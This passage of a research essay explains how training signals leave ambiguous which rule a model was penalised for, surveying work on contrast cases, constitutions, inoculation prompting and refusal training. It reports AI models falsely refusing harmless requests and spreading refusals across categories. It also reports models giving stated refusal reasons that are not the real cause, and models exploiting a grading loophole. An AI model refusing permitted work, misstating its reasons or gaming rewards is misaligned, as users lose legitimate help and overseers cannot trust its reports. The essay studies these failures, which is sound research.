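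If more than one possibility remains, the learner can ask what individual detectors mean. Takemura and colleagues show that a number of questions logarithmic in the number of possibilities is enough when each question splits the remaining possibilities evenly among its possible answers. In the worst case, each answer eliminates only one possibility, and the learner may have to ask about every detector whose meaning is still uncertain.

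The same check works for lists of rules. A trainer could take a planned batch of replies and the intended rules, then search for another list that would produce the same verdicts. The condition about even division also applies. With three rules in force among 60 candidates, a first reply that breaks 12 candidates divides the possible lists most evenly, leaving 17,296 after a "good" and 16,924 after a "bad". If the trainer can only produce replies that break one candidate each, the number of verdicts needed rises back to 59.

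### Building the cases in practice

A reply that breaks 12 chosen rules and no others would read strangely. It might give a dose, name a neighbour, swear and break nine other rules, and a rater could reject it simply for being incoherent. Pooled blood tests have the opposite problem, since a large pool can dilute an infected sample until the test misses it. In both cases, the simple OR becomes less reliable as the pool grows.

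Replies that break exactly one rule are also hard to make. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a prompt that tells a language model to improve one attribute of a response significantly, leave every other attribute unchanged, and then check its own work. But models don't reliably do this. *RATE* (2024) found that rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment can also alter its grammar or tone. It tests for such side effects by having the model rewrite the text again to restore the original sentiment. If nothing else had changed, the reward model's scores should return to their original values. Similarly, an edit that removes Hale's name may also make the story vaguer or the reply less friendly, and the rater may respond to that instead.

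Some combinations of broken rules are impossible to build. No reply can quote a drug dose to a patient without giving medical advice, so a contrast case can break the broader rule against medical advice alone, but not the narrower rule against quoting doses. *AC-DC* (2020), on group testing for Covid-19, notes that a similar restriction, where only people connected in a particular way may share a pool, significantly increases the number of tests.

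Feedback from deployment is harder still to use, because nobody chose the cases. Users judge whatever the assistant says to them, and an operator can't reasonably disclose a stranger's medical history to find out whether anyone objects. Learning from unchosen examples can easily lead a program to infer false rules. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that sees two solved 4×4 Sudoku grids that both happen to have four different numbers on the main diagonal, and concludes that every solution must.

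To isolate the diagonal rule, the program composes a contrast case, a grid that breaks that rule and satisfies every other candidate, then asks whether the grid is valid. A single "yes" eliminates the diagonal rule, but a "no" is weaker evidence because a constraint missing from the list might be responsible. With the settings used, a "no" raises confidence in the rule from 50% to only 58%.

Sometimes the program can't find such a grid, usually because the other candidates already imply the rule. It then accepts the rule without a test. This is harmless if the other candidates are genuine. But if neither of two false candidates can be broken without breaking the other, the program will accept both. Trainers face a similar problem with an assistant that tells a story about a neighbour whenever it quotes a dose. They could write an artificial reply to separate the two rules, but only if they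 had thought of both.

These methods also depend on correct answers. Tsouros and Stergiou point out that earlier constraint acquisition algorithms were guaranteed to work only if the user never made a mistake, and *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* describes work on noisy data as recent and still lacking a clearly defined realistic use. With repeated halving, one wrong verdict usually sends the search into the wrong half. If a rater errs at random one time in ten, the chance that all 18 verdicts in the 60-candidate example are correct is only 15%. Taking the majority of three independent raters on each reply raises that chance to 60%, but uses 54 verdicts, nearly as many as trying the candidates one at a time with a single rater.

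## Which rule the learner blames when the evidence does not decide

Often nobody supplies the contrast case that would separate two rules, but the assistant still has to either include a dose or leave it out when it answers the next question about back pain. A learner that keeps a list of candidate rules then relies on its earlier beliefs to decide which one was broken. In a trained network, which rule is treated as broken depends on how the training procedure assigns blame and on what earlier training has made easy to represent.

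### Prior belief

Suppose exactly one of two rules is in force, either "don't name private people" or "don't quote doses", and every reply so far broke both or neither. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(names | verdicts) / P(doses | verdicts) = [P(names) / P(doses)] × [P(verdicts | names) / P(verdicts | doses)]

The last fraction compares how well the two rules predict the verdicts. Here both do so equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A learner that starts with odds of four to one for the names rule over the doses rule will still have those odds after ten thousand verdicts.

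A contrast case does change the odds. Suppose the rater marks a reply with a dose and no name "bad". If the rater never errs, this verdict eliminates the names rule. If the rater errs one time in ten, the verdict is nine times as likely under the doses rule as under the names rule, so the odds go from 4 to 1 for the names rule to 9 to 4 against it, which leaves the names rule with a 31% probability.

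Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use a prior from a language model to infer which program a user has in mind from examples of its inputs and outputs. Their algorithm asks the user for the output on the most informative input, discards every program that gives a different output, and stops when one group of equivalent programs holds more than half of the remaining probability. They prove that the algorithm returns the wrong group exactly when some rival with a higher prior probability fits every answer the user gave. So when no question has separated an unusual rule from a more plausible one, the algorithm favors the more plausible rule.

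An unusual rule also takes longer to find. If the correct group has prior probability p (at most one half) and every answer is sure to carry at least γ bits, the number of questions is at most

(1/γ) log₂(1/2p) + 1,

with the first term rounded down. For yes-or-no answers of which neither is ever more than about 71% likely, γ is half a bit. The limit is then 11 questions for a rule with a prior of 1 in 64, and 19 for one with a prior of 1 in 1,024. On a benchmark of Python programs, the method improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over an agent that relied on the language model alone. Chan and Cotterell found that the remaining errors had much to do with the prior, because the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated.

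### Blame shared between two features

Most training never lists candidate rules. A simple classifier learns a weight for each feature of a reply, adds up the weights of the features present, adds a constant called the bias, and turns the total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose the bias is −3 and the weights for "quotes a dose" and "names a private person" are 3 each:

| The reply contains | Total | Predicted chance of disapproval |
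|---|---|---|
| A dose and a name | 3 | 95% |
| Only one of them | 0 | 50% |
| Neither | −3 | 5% |

If the training data contain only replies with both features or neither, weights of 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or 10 and −4 fit equally well, because only their sum matters. The usual training procedure settles on equal weights if they start equal. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the prediction error times the value of its feature, and since the two features have the same value in every reply, both weights change by the same amount. Developers often add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which also favors equal weights, because 3² + 3² is 18 and 6² + 0² is 36.

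The classifier has learned neither rule. If an operator blocks replies with a predicted chance above 40%, the assistant can't quote a dose to anybody, which leads to false refusals (covered in the next section). If the threshold is 60%, a reply about Martin Hale's back gets through as long as it doesn't mention his ibuprofen.

The classifier's 50% in the table is roughly what a learner that gave the two rules equal probability would predict, but the two respond differently to the next verdict. Suppose a reply with only a dose comes back "bad". A learner that expects just one rule to be in force now gives the names rule a lower probability. Statisticians call this *explaining away*, because once one cause accounts for the evidence, the other loses support. The classifier instead raises its prediction for a reply with only a name from 50% to 62%. After one training step with a learning rate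 of 1, its bias is −2.5, the weight for doses is 3.5 and the weight for names is still 3. Apart from the penalty, only approval of a reply that names somebody would lower the weight for names.

Equal blame also requires equally strong signals. If the network registers a dose with value 2 and a name with value 1, and both weights start at zero, the dose ends up contributing four times as much to the total as the name. With the bias still at −3 and the joint contribution still at 6, the predicted probability of disapproval is now 86% for a dose alone and 14% for a name alone. The dose gets most of the blame because its signal is stronger, whatever the rater had in mind.

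### Guessing hidden rules

Pretraining largely determines which features a language model picks up easily. Some of these preferences show up in Hugging Face's Eleusis benchmark, which is adapted from a card game. The model must work out a secret rule from which cards are accepted and which are rejected. The rules "only face cards" and "only aces, twos and threes" are equally complex as computer code, but models found the first more easily, presumably because people talk about face cards and have no word for the other group.

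The best-known game of this kind comes from the psychologist Peter Wason, who in 1960 showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked for the rule behind them. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many people settled on something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and tested it with examples like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules. Only six of the 29 participants gave the correct rule on their first attempt, though 21 eventually found it.

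In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) built 80 such games for language models. Each begins with three numbers that fit four different rules, so the opening evidence does not decide between them. Across eleven set-ups, with up to 45 turns, success ranged from 6% for a small model without step-by-step reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompts that encouraged the models to look for counterexamples raised average success in the six reasoning set-ups from 42% to 56%. The prompts helped less reliably without reasoning, and one of the two cut Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 10%.

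*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tests whether models can infer a category from examples. A model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and have to discover that the rule is "animals" rather than "vertebrates" or "mammals". GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the twelve models, at 75%, and models that tested examples outside their current guess did better than those that looked for confirmation. The first guesses were usually too narrow, partly because the opening examples always came from a narrow part of the true category. Feedback on an AI system can be lopsided in the same way. If all the bad verdicts concern neighbours' back injuries, "don't describe people's injuries" will fit the evidence but won't cover a question about a divorce.

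Newer models have replaced all of these and may well score higher. The games are also easier in one respect than learning from a batch of verdicts, because the player chooses what to test next. Overconfidence may matter more than the scores, because a learner that is sure of its first guess has no reason to look for a contrast case. When models in the Eleusis games gave a rule an 80% chance of being correct, they were often right closer to 20% of the time, though GPT-5.2 Pro was well calibrated.

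### Guessing people's reasons

Familiarity with people should help more when the hidden rule reflects something people object to. A language model has seen many complaints about breaches of privacy and few about house numbers, so its first guess about the Hale reply would probably be sensible, though it could still be wrong.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators compare two replies and write down their reasons. A user announces, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely ask for clarification. The first apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The second is longer, says the assistant is there to help, and picks out the two words it doesn't understand. The annotator preferred the second, writing that the first came across as a little snarky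 and that asking for English seemed dismissive. Anyone who saw only the preference label might conclude that the annotator wanted more detail. A model trained on that conclusion would learn to write longer replies, perhaps while remaining just as dismissive.

Recovering principles from labels alone is the aim of *inverse constitutional AI*. In ordinary constitutional AI, a developer writes the principles and a model uses them to judge outputs. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards:

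1. A language model sees two replies and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
2. The program groups similar proposals.
3. It keeps one from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the data, to see how often it picks the reply the annotator picked.
5. The program keeps the principles that do best.

Researchers check the finished list by having another model use it to judge replies, then counting how many of the original choices that model reproduces. The method can overcome a model's own preferences. When Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in a set of human judgements, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices by default and 66% when given a list recovered from the reversed data.

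A principle that reproduces a choice isn't necessarily the reason for it. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show annotators used any of the principles they found. One candidate principle, choosing the overly lengthy response, matched 57% of the choices to which it applied in a large set of users' votes, though presumably few users were trying to reward padding.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, found that lists with quite different content could reproduce the choices about equally well. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they chose the same reply about 73% of the time, compared with 81% for one model asked twice. So two models could have the same list of recovered rules and still disagree about what it forbids.

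Bell and colleagues replace the guess in the first step. In their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, a language model rewrites the annotator's stated reason as one or more general principles. The program clusters these, a model summarises the five most central in each cluster, and the program scores each summary by how well it predicts the annotators' choices. This yields half of the final list. The other half comes from a second dataset, PRISM, in which people described in general terms how AI should behave. For comparison, the researchers ran inverse constitutional AI on the HelpSteer2 labels without the reasons. Each method produced ten principles, and 51 people compared the two lists:

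| Question | Preferred the grounded list | Preferred the list from labels alone | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI across the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Likely consensus | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The margins are large but hard to attribute to the annotators' reasons, because the grounded list also drew on the PRISM statements. Participants explained their two overall preferences in writing, and all 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded list. Those topics are rare in the HelpSteer2 reasons. Fairness-related words appear in 0.7% of them, compared with 11.5% of the PRISM statements. A list built from the reasons alone would have made a cleaner comparison. Another 50 people rated principles one at a time and saw little difference between the methods,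 except that principles inferred from labels scored slightly higher on fairness.

The researchers also trained a copy of the same small model, Mistral-7B, on each list. The two models scored about the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (62.4% for the grounded list and 62.1% for the other), and on BBQ, a test of social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). Neither benchmark was likely to show whether a model had learned the right reason for a preference. The models differed much more on 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. By the researchers' own coding, the model trained on the grounded list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, and the other model in 37%. Here too, the general statements about safety may account for most of the difference. The clearest evidence that stated reasons matter for attribution is still a single example, the flurk one.

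### Stating the reason during training

A developer who knows why a behaviour earns reward can say so in the prompt, and this can change which habit a model learns from the same examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the training instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

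Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe this as explaining away. A single reward can combine scores for several concepts, c₁, c₂ and so on. If the concepts are independent, the ideal trained model π* differs from the starting model π₀ by one term for each:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x),

where x is the prompt, y the response, β controls how far training may move the model, and K(x) doesn't depend on the response. If an instruction already makes Spanish likely, it accounts for the Spanish term, and training has only the rest to teach.

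The same method also works when the training data contain a misleading cue. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate restaurant reviews on data in which every review that mentioned the ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. They tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Instructions about an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, did much worse. But the method can be brittle. In another task, changing "behave" to "respond" in the instruction removed much of the benefit.

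These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole in the grading almost every time while the training prompt contained an extra instruction, and almost never once it was removed. But Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite work that found only partial protection against such exploits, and other work that attributes part of the effect to having any fixed prompt during training. The content of the prompt does seem to matter in some cases, because a similarly worded placebo that left out the undesired behaviour didn't work when Tan and colleagues tried it. Anthropic has used the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6.

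These experiments all concern behaviour that training rewards or presents for imitation, and none of them gives the model an explanation for a disapproval. Developers could try this by telling the model during training that this particular grader marks down any mention of ibuprofen, in the hope that a "bad" on the Hale reply wouldn't discourage it from discussing ibuprofen elsewhere. The results with reward make this worth trying, but they don't show that it would work. Developers can also supply the intended reason before fine-tuning, in documents the model trains on, as the section on constitutions describes.

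### Reading a verdict as a message

When a person disapproves without stating a reason, the learner can ask what that person was trying to communicate. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two accounts of how people teach. A punishment could serve to make a behaviour less attractive, or it could signal which behaviour the teacher wants to a learner who will consider why it was given. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly favoured the second use. Such feedback can backfire if the learner treats it as plain reinforcement. For example, if a teacher praises every step in the right direction, a learner that only seeks praise can get more of it by stepping back and forth than by finishing.

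If the learner treats the verdict as a message, the teacher's choice of example also becomes evidence, which can break a tie that remains after applying Bayes' rule to the verdict alone. Suppose a teacher sees two replies, one with a dose and a name and one with only a dose, and rejects one as a lesson. If the rule forbids names, only the first reply will do. If it forbids doses, either will, and the teacher might pick the first half the time. Rejecting the first reply is therefore twice as likely under the names rule, so even odds become 2 to 1 in its favour. The inference fails for a paid rater working through a queue, who didn't choose the examples and may not be trying to teach anything.

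It also fails if the learner is wrong about what the person believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that people praised for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that accounted for this mistake could attribute the praise to grasping. Likewise, a learner that accounted for raters mistaking Hale for a public figure need not infer from their approval that private people's injuries are an acceptable subject.

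Some ambiguity can remain even if the learner knows the raters' beliefs perfectly. In Lang and Forré's model, a person's feedback is the sum of the features they think are present, each multiplied by how much they like or dislike it. If raters always perceive doses and names together and in equal strength, their feedback determines only the sum of the two values, as with the classifier's weights. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, but they suggest adapting large pretrained models to estimate what raters believe in practice. The decision would then depend partly on those models' assumptions about people.

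## Refusal training: when the model learns the wrong reason to decline

In fine-tuning for refusal, a training example might pair the request "How do I blow up a house?" with a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Requests about drugs, burglary or forged money get nearly the same reply, so the reply marks a request as one to decline without indicating what was wrong with it.

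Several policies would produce the same refusal. The model could decline requests to destroy property, requests about explosions, or any request that contains "blow up". If it learns the last of these, it will also decline "How do I blow up a balloon?" In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a model that declined this question and advised handling balloons with caution. Developers usually mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, which rules out a policy of declining everything. But few ordinary requests mention blowing anything up, so they don't distinguish between the other policies.

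### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses this spread during training. A training step that makes refusal more likely for prompt x also changes the model's response to another prompt x′. Roughly,

change in refusal on x′ ≈ step size × K(x′, x) × remaining error on x,

where K measures how similarly the network processes the two prompts at that point in training. Two prompts can have a high K although they mean quite different things. K was particularly high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, and it stayed high throughout safety training.

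Harmful prompts also contain plenty of harmless wording, which can come to trigger refusals. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" may sound alarming, but they are routine terms in SQL, a database language. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts such triggers from the harmful training data and builds harmless examples around them, which work as contrast cases because they keep the suspicious wording without the harm. Training with 248 of these examples gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than training with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

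The best-known benchmark of false refusal, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that overlap in wording with unsafe ones. OKTest is similar, and OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites an OR-Bench finding that models' safety scores and false-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models. This suggests a trade-off, though the rates vary too much between models for it to be fixed. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 open models to rate how offensive a text was while adopting a persona, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. In the Gemma family, refusals rose from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13% for the later Gemma 2 9B.

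False refusal still occurs in newer models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on the same biology research prompts and found overall refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate requests.

### Training on the refusal, the reason or both

Kim and Kim tested whether the form of the training replies causes some of these errors. They used the base versions of four models to avoid the effects of earlier instruction training, and fine-tuned each on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. Most of the original safe replies began with a stock refusal and continued with a rationale. Kim and Kim had a larger language model rewrite them, then trained separate copies of each model on the refusal alone, the rationale alone, or the refusal followed by the rationale.

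The experiments also varied how closely the rationale referred to the request. When a user asks about making counterfeit money, a request-specific rationale begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and a generic one begins "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the resulting models complied with. An automated judge counted a reply as compliant only if it provided what the user wanted, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters.

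| Model | Refusal only | Rationale only | Refusal, then rationale | Generic rationale | Request-specific rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 71 | 39 | 66 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 56 | 75 | 49 | 69 | 83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 68 | 44 | 60 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31 | 65 | 37 | 60 | 72 |

Of the first three versions, training on the rationale alone also gave the highest compliance on OKTest. The Llama model scored 60% with the rationale alone, 44% with the refusal alone, and 41% with the two combined. The advantage persisted in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples.

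The loss in safety seems small. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, no model in the table complied more than 6% of the time. On a second set, MaliciousInstruct, the Llama model's compliance rose from 2% with a refusal, with or without a rationale, to 6% with the rationale alone. Mistral's rose from 0% with both parts to 6% with the rationale alone, and reached 8% with request-specific rationales. But these increases depend on the judge. When GPT-5.1 judged the same benchmark, no model in any of these conditions exceeded 2%, and the Llama model scored 2% with either the refusal or the rationale alone. Kim and Kim note that their own safety judge counted even indirect or vague help as compliance, which may have penalised models that had never learned to open with a clear "no".

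General ability changed little on average. The exception was Qwen's score on grade-school maths problems, which was 82% after training on refusals alone, 76% after both parts and 69% after rationales alone. Mistral and Gemma did best on the same test after training on rationales alone, so there is no clear pattern across models.

### Why a reason after a refusal didn't help

Three of the four models in the table falsely refused more often after training on replies with both the refusal and the rationale than after training on the refusal alone. This pattern isn't stable, since Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B showed the opposite. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 50% of XSTest after training on both parts and 38% after training on refusals alone. But in every model the combination did much worse than the rationale alone, even though it contains the whole rationale, so the rationale's benefit can't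 come simply from giving the model more information.

Kim and Kim tried several other versions of the training replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts was as follows:

| Training reply | Compliance |
|---|---|
| First sentence of the rationale only | 74% |
| Full rationale | 71% |
| Rationale with the refusal at the end | 60% |
| Rationale with the refusal in the middle | 58% |
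| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then the rationale | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then the rationale | 44% |
| Stock refusal, then the rationale | 39% |

Length doesn't explain the differences, because the one-sentence rationales were about as long as the bare refusals. The polite greeting did nearly as much damage as the stock refusal, even though it contains no hint of danger. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with the greeting thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the model trained on plain rationales explained how to use epoxy putty.

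A likely explanation is that a language model writes from left to right, and training scores each word given the prompt and the words before it. If every safety reply opens the same way, the model can predict the opening from any cue that separates the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones, such as the phrase "blow up". By the time it reaches the rationale, it has already written the refusal, so training on the rationale teaches it how to continue a refusal more than when to start one. To open with "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model has to work out what the user wants before it writes the first word. This explanation is incomplete, since a refusal at the very end still lowered compliance by 11 points.

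Some of the 12 to 14 point gap between generic and request-specific rationales may also come from repetition, as with the greeting, rather than from naming the problem. Kim and Kim's two published examples of generic rationales both open with "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

Another experiment tied the refusals to particular words. Kim and Kim trained five versions of each model, one for each of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each version, only the roughly 51 replies to requests containing that word began with a refusal. They then tested 50 harmless prompts per word. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding refusals to the "shoot" replies lowered compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts from 88% to 72%. For "steal", compliance fell from 64% to 52%. Some of the effect spread to other words. Compliance with "money" prompts fell from 60% to 36% when refusals were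 added to the "money" replies, and to 42% when they were added to the replies for any of the other four words.

Kim and Kim looked at which words in a prompt influenced the first word of the Llama model's response. They blanked out one word at a time, measured how the prediction changed, and sorted the results by hand. The prediction depended on meaningful parts of the prompt in 78 of 79 XSTest cases after training on rationales alone, but in only seven after training on both parts. In the remaining cases, it depended on a risky-sounding word (48) or something irrelevant (24).

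Plain rationales helped even without fine-tuning, when Kim and Kim put a few example replies in the prompt. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which doesn't train the model to copy a fixed reply, so the result may not apply there.

### Refusals that spread between harm categories

A model can also blur the boundary between one rule and another. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, strengthened refusals in one category of harm at a time by changing less than 5% of a model's weights. They then tested the edited models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. These are some of the refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

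| Test requests | Original model | Edited for crime | Edited for health | Edited for sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88 | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| Health | 50 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Legal advice and related | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An edit meant for crime raised refusals of health requests by more than the edit meant for health. The ten-point difference is weak evidence because SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, so it may reflect a single prompt. The overall rise in health refusals was much larger, at 30 to 40 points in the Llama model and 40 to 60 points in the smaller Gemma-3-4B, where they went from 10% to between 50% and 70%. Kasliwal and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

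The spread has a counterpart inside the network. Kasliwal and colleagues located the parts of the network that mattered most for refusal in each category and found that pairs of categories shared an average of 57% of the parts that mattered for either one.

Developers often want this kind of transfer because they can't list every harm in advance. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports that models that handle images and text learned to behave safely on types of harm absent from their training data. But transfer also makes rules hard to change separately. An operator who tightens the rules on crime may also make the assistant less willing to discuss ibuprofen.

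This can happen even when the model still distinguishes between categories. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) describes signals for particular kinds of harm that remain after the researchers remove the part shared with harm in general. These signals can induce refusals on their own and can also amplify the general signal later in the network. So a model may represent a request as medical and still process it through much the same refusal mechanism as a request about burglary.

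Naming the type of refusal during training can keep the rules more separate. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), the training replies include a marker for the type of refusal, and developers can later suppress one marker to reduce refusals of that type. Someone must first label the examples by type.

### The reasons models give

Newer models usually explain their refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies that didn't comply:

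| Reason in the reply | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Ethics: the request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| Policy: the model's own rules or guidelines forbid it | 6% |
| Capacity: the model is unable to do it | 1% |

Most of the refusals without a stated reason came from older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Few replies mentioned a policy, although companies publish policies that cover many of these requests. A user told that a request is harmful learns little about which rule applies or who could change it.

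It is also unclear how often the reason a model gives for refusing is the real one. When a user asked Kim and Kim's Llama model only for advice about the cracked pipe, the version trained on both parts apologised and said that, as an AI, it had no physical capabilities to fix pipes. The words "crack" and "pipe", which both appear in requests about drugs, are a more plausible trigger. Li and colleagues would correctly class this reply as a refusal based on capacity, because their categories describe the text of a refusal, not its cause.

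Experiments on models' internals suggest that the wording of a refusal can vary independently of the decision to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies eleven types of refusal, each with its own direction in the model's activations, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that strengthening any of the eleven produces about the same refusal rate, and that the directions differ mainly in how they make the model refuse. If an intervention can change the wording while the refusal rate stays about the same, the wording is weak evidence of why the model refused.

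Reasoning that comes before the decision may be more informative. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Fixing the reasoning made the final decision vary much less, so the written reasoning does affect the outcome. But in models trained to imitate a larger model's output, small differences in the opening sentence could determine whether the model refused, and a sentence can have that effect without correctly identifying the rule.

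A developer can test a stated reason with a contrast case. Suppose an assistant declines a question about back pain and cites Martin Hale's privacy. The developer can ask the same question without mentioning Hale. If the assistant still declines, privacy wasn't the only reason and may not have been a reason at all.

### Refusing to help with unjust rules

A model can also learn too broad a lesson about rule-breaking. Examples of declining to help with theft or fraud fit both "don't help people break rules" and "don't help people break rules that deserve to be followed". To distinguish these, the training data would need to include requests to get around an indefensible rule.

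Pattison and colleagues wrote a test set of this kind with the help of a language model. Its 1,290 requests include some from people trying to get round a retroactive workplace rule, a discriminatory housing policy or an order from a body with no authority over them. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. A control group contained requests to evade rules that were just and properly applied.

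Across 18 configurations from early 2026, models declined 75.4% of requests to get round an indefensible rule, including by offering sympathy or suggesting a lawyer without giving the help requested. Some of the refusals may have been reasonable on other grounds, since an automated check flagged 57% of the cases as requiring potentially dangerous knowledge. Models still declined 59.6% of the remaining cases.

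The models were somewhat sensitive to the difference, helping with 24.6% of requests against indefensible rules and 4.2% of the controls. But none combined a high rate of help on requests against indefensible rules with a low rate on the controls. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests against indefensible rules, but also with 33.5% of the controls. Five versions of GPT-5.4 helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of requests against indefensible rules.

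An automated judge found that 57.5% of these refusals discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. That figure is probably too high, because the judge flagged such discussion more readily than human reviewers did. Still, the models apparently had at least some of the relevant considerations available and declined anyway. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. When researchers transferred more and more of a model's internal moral representation from one prompt to another, its moral judgements kept shifting, but its refusals soon stopped changing.

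Pattison and colleagues didn't examine training data, so they can't show that missing contrast cases caused the pattern. A developer might also prefer some caution here, because the model has only the user's side of the story. The test cases were written to make the injustice obvious, which it seldom is in real disputes with landlords.

### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

OpenAI has moved away from training that depends mainly on whether a request looks harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method it adopted for GPT-5, which judges the answer. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

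r = h × s.

Some invented scores for the user with the sore back illustrate this. The original reply, with its dose and its story about Hale, might be helpful (h = 0.9) but seriously unsafe (s = 0), so it gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal is safe (s = 1) but barely helpful (h = 0.1), so it gets 0.1. General information about ibuprofen, with a suggestion to ask a pharmacist, might get 0.8. Reacting to a suspicious word is no longer a good strategy, because a needless refusal loses most of the available reward.

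Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policies, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. In automated grading, the new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests, though its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

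In the controlled comparison, the new model's helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, where it offered warnings and alternatives instead of a flat "no", but only slightly for harmless ones. This is good evidence that the method makes safe answers more useful, but the evidence on false refusals is weaker. Yuan and colleagues also didn't report results on XSTest or OKTest, so their figures can't be compared with Kim and Kim's.

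The reward is also still a single number, so a score of 0.4 could mean a perfectly safe answer of limited use (0.4 × 1) or a useful answer that partly broke a policy (0.8 × 0.5). OpenAI partly compensates for this with an earlier stage of fine-tuning that teaches the model to reason about the written policy for the request's category. But each request has only one category. If a grader checked the reply about Martin Hale only against a health policy, it could penalise the dose and miss the disclosure of his slipped disc.

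## Training on a constitution: many written principles, one score

It can still be hard to infer which rule was broken when the rules are written in a constitution, because a grader that applies a written principle usually passes on only a preference or a score. The labeler who marks the Hale reply with the privacy provision at hand does the same.

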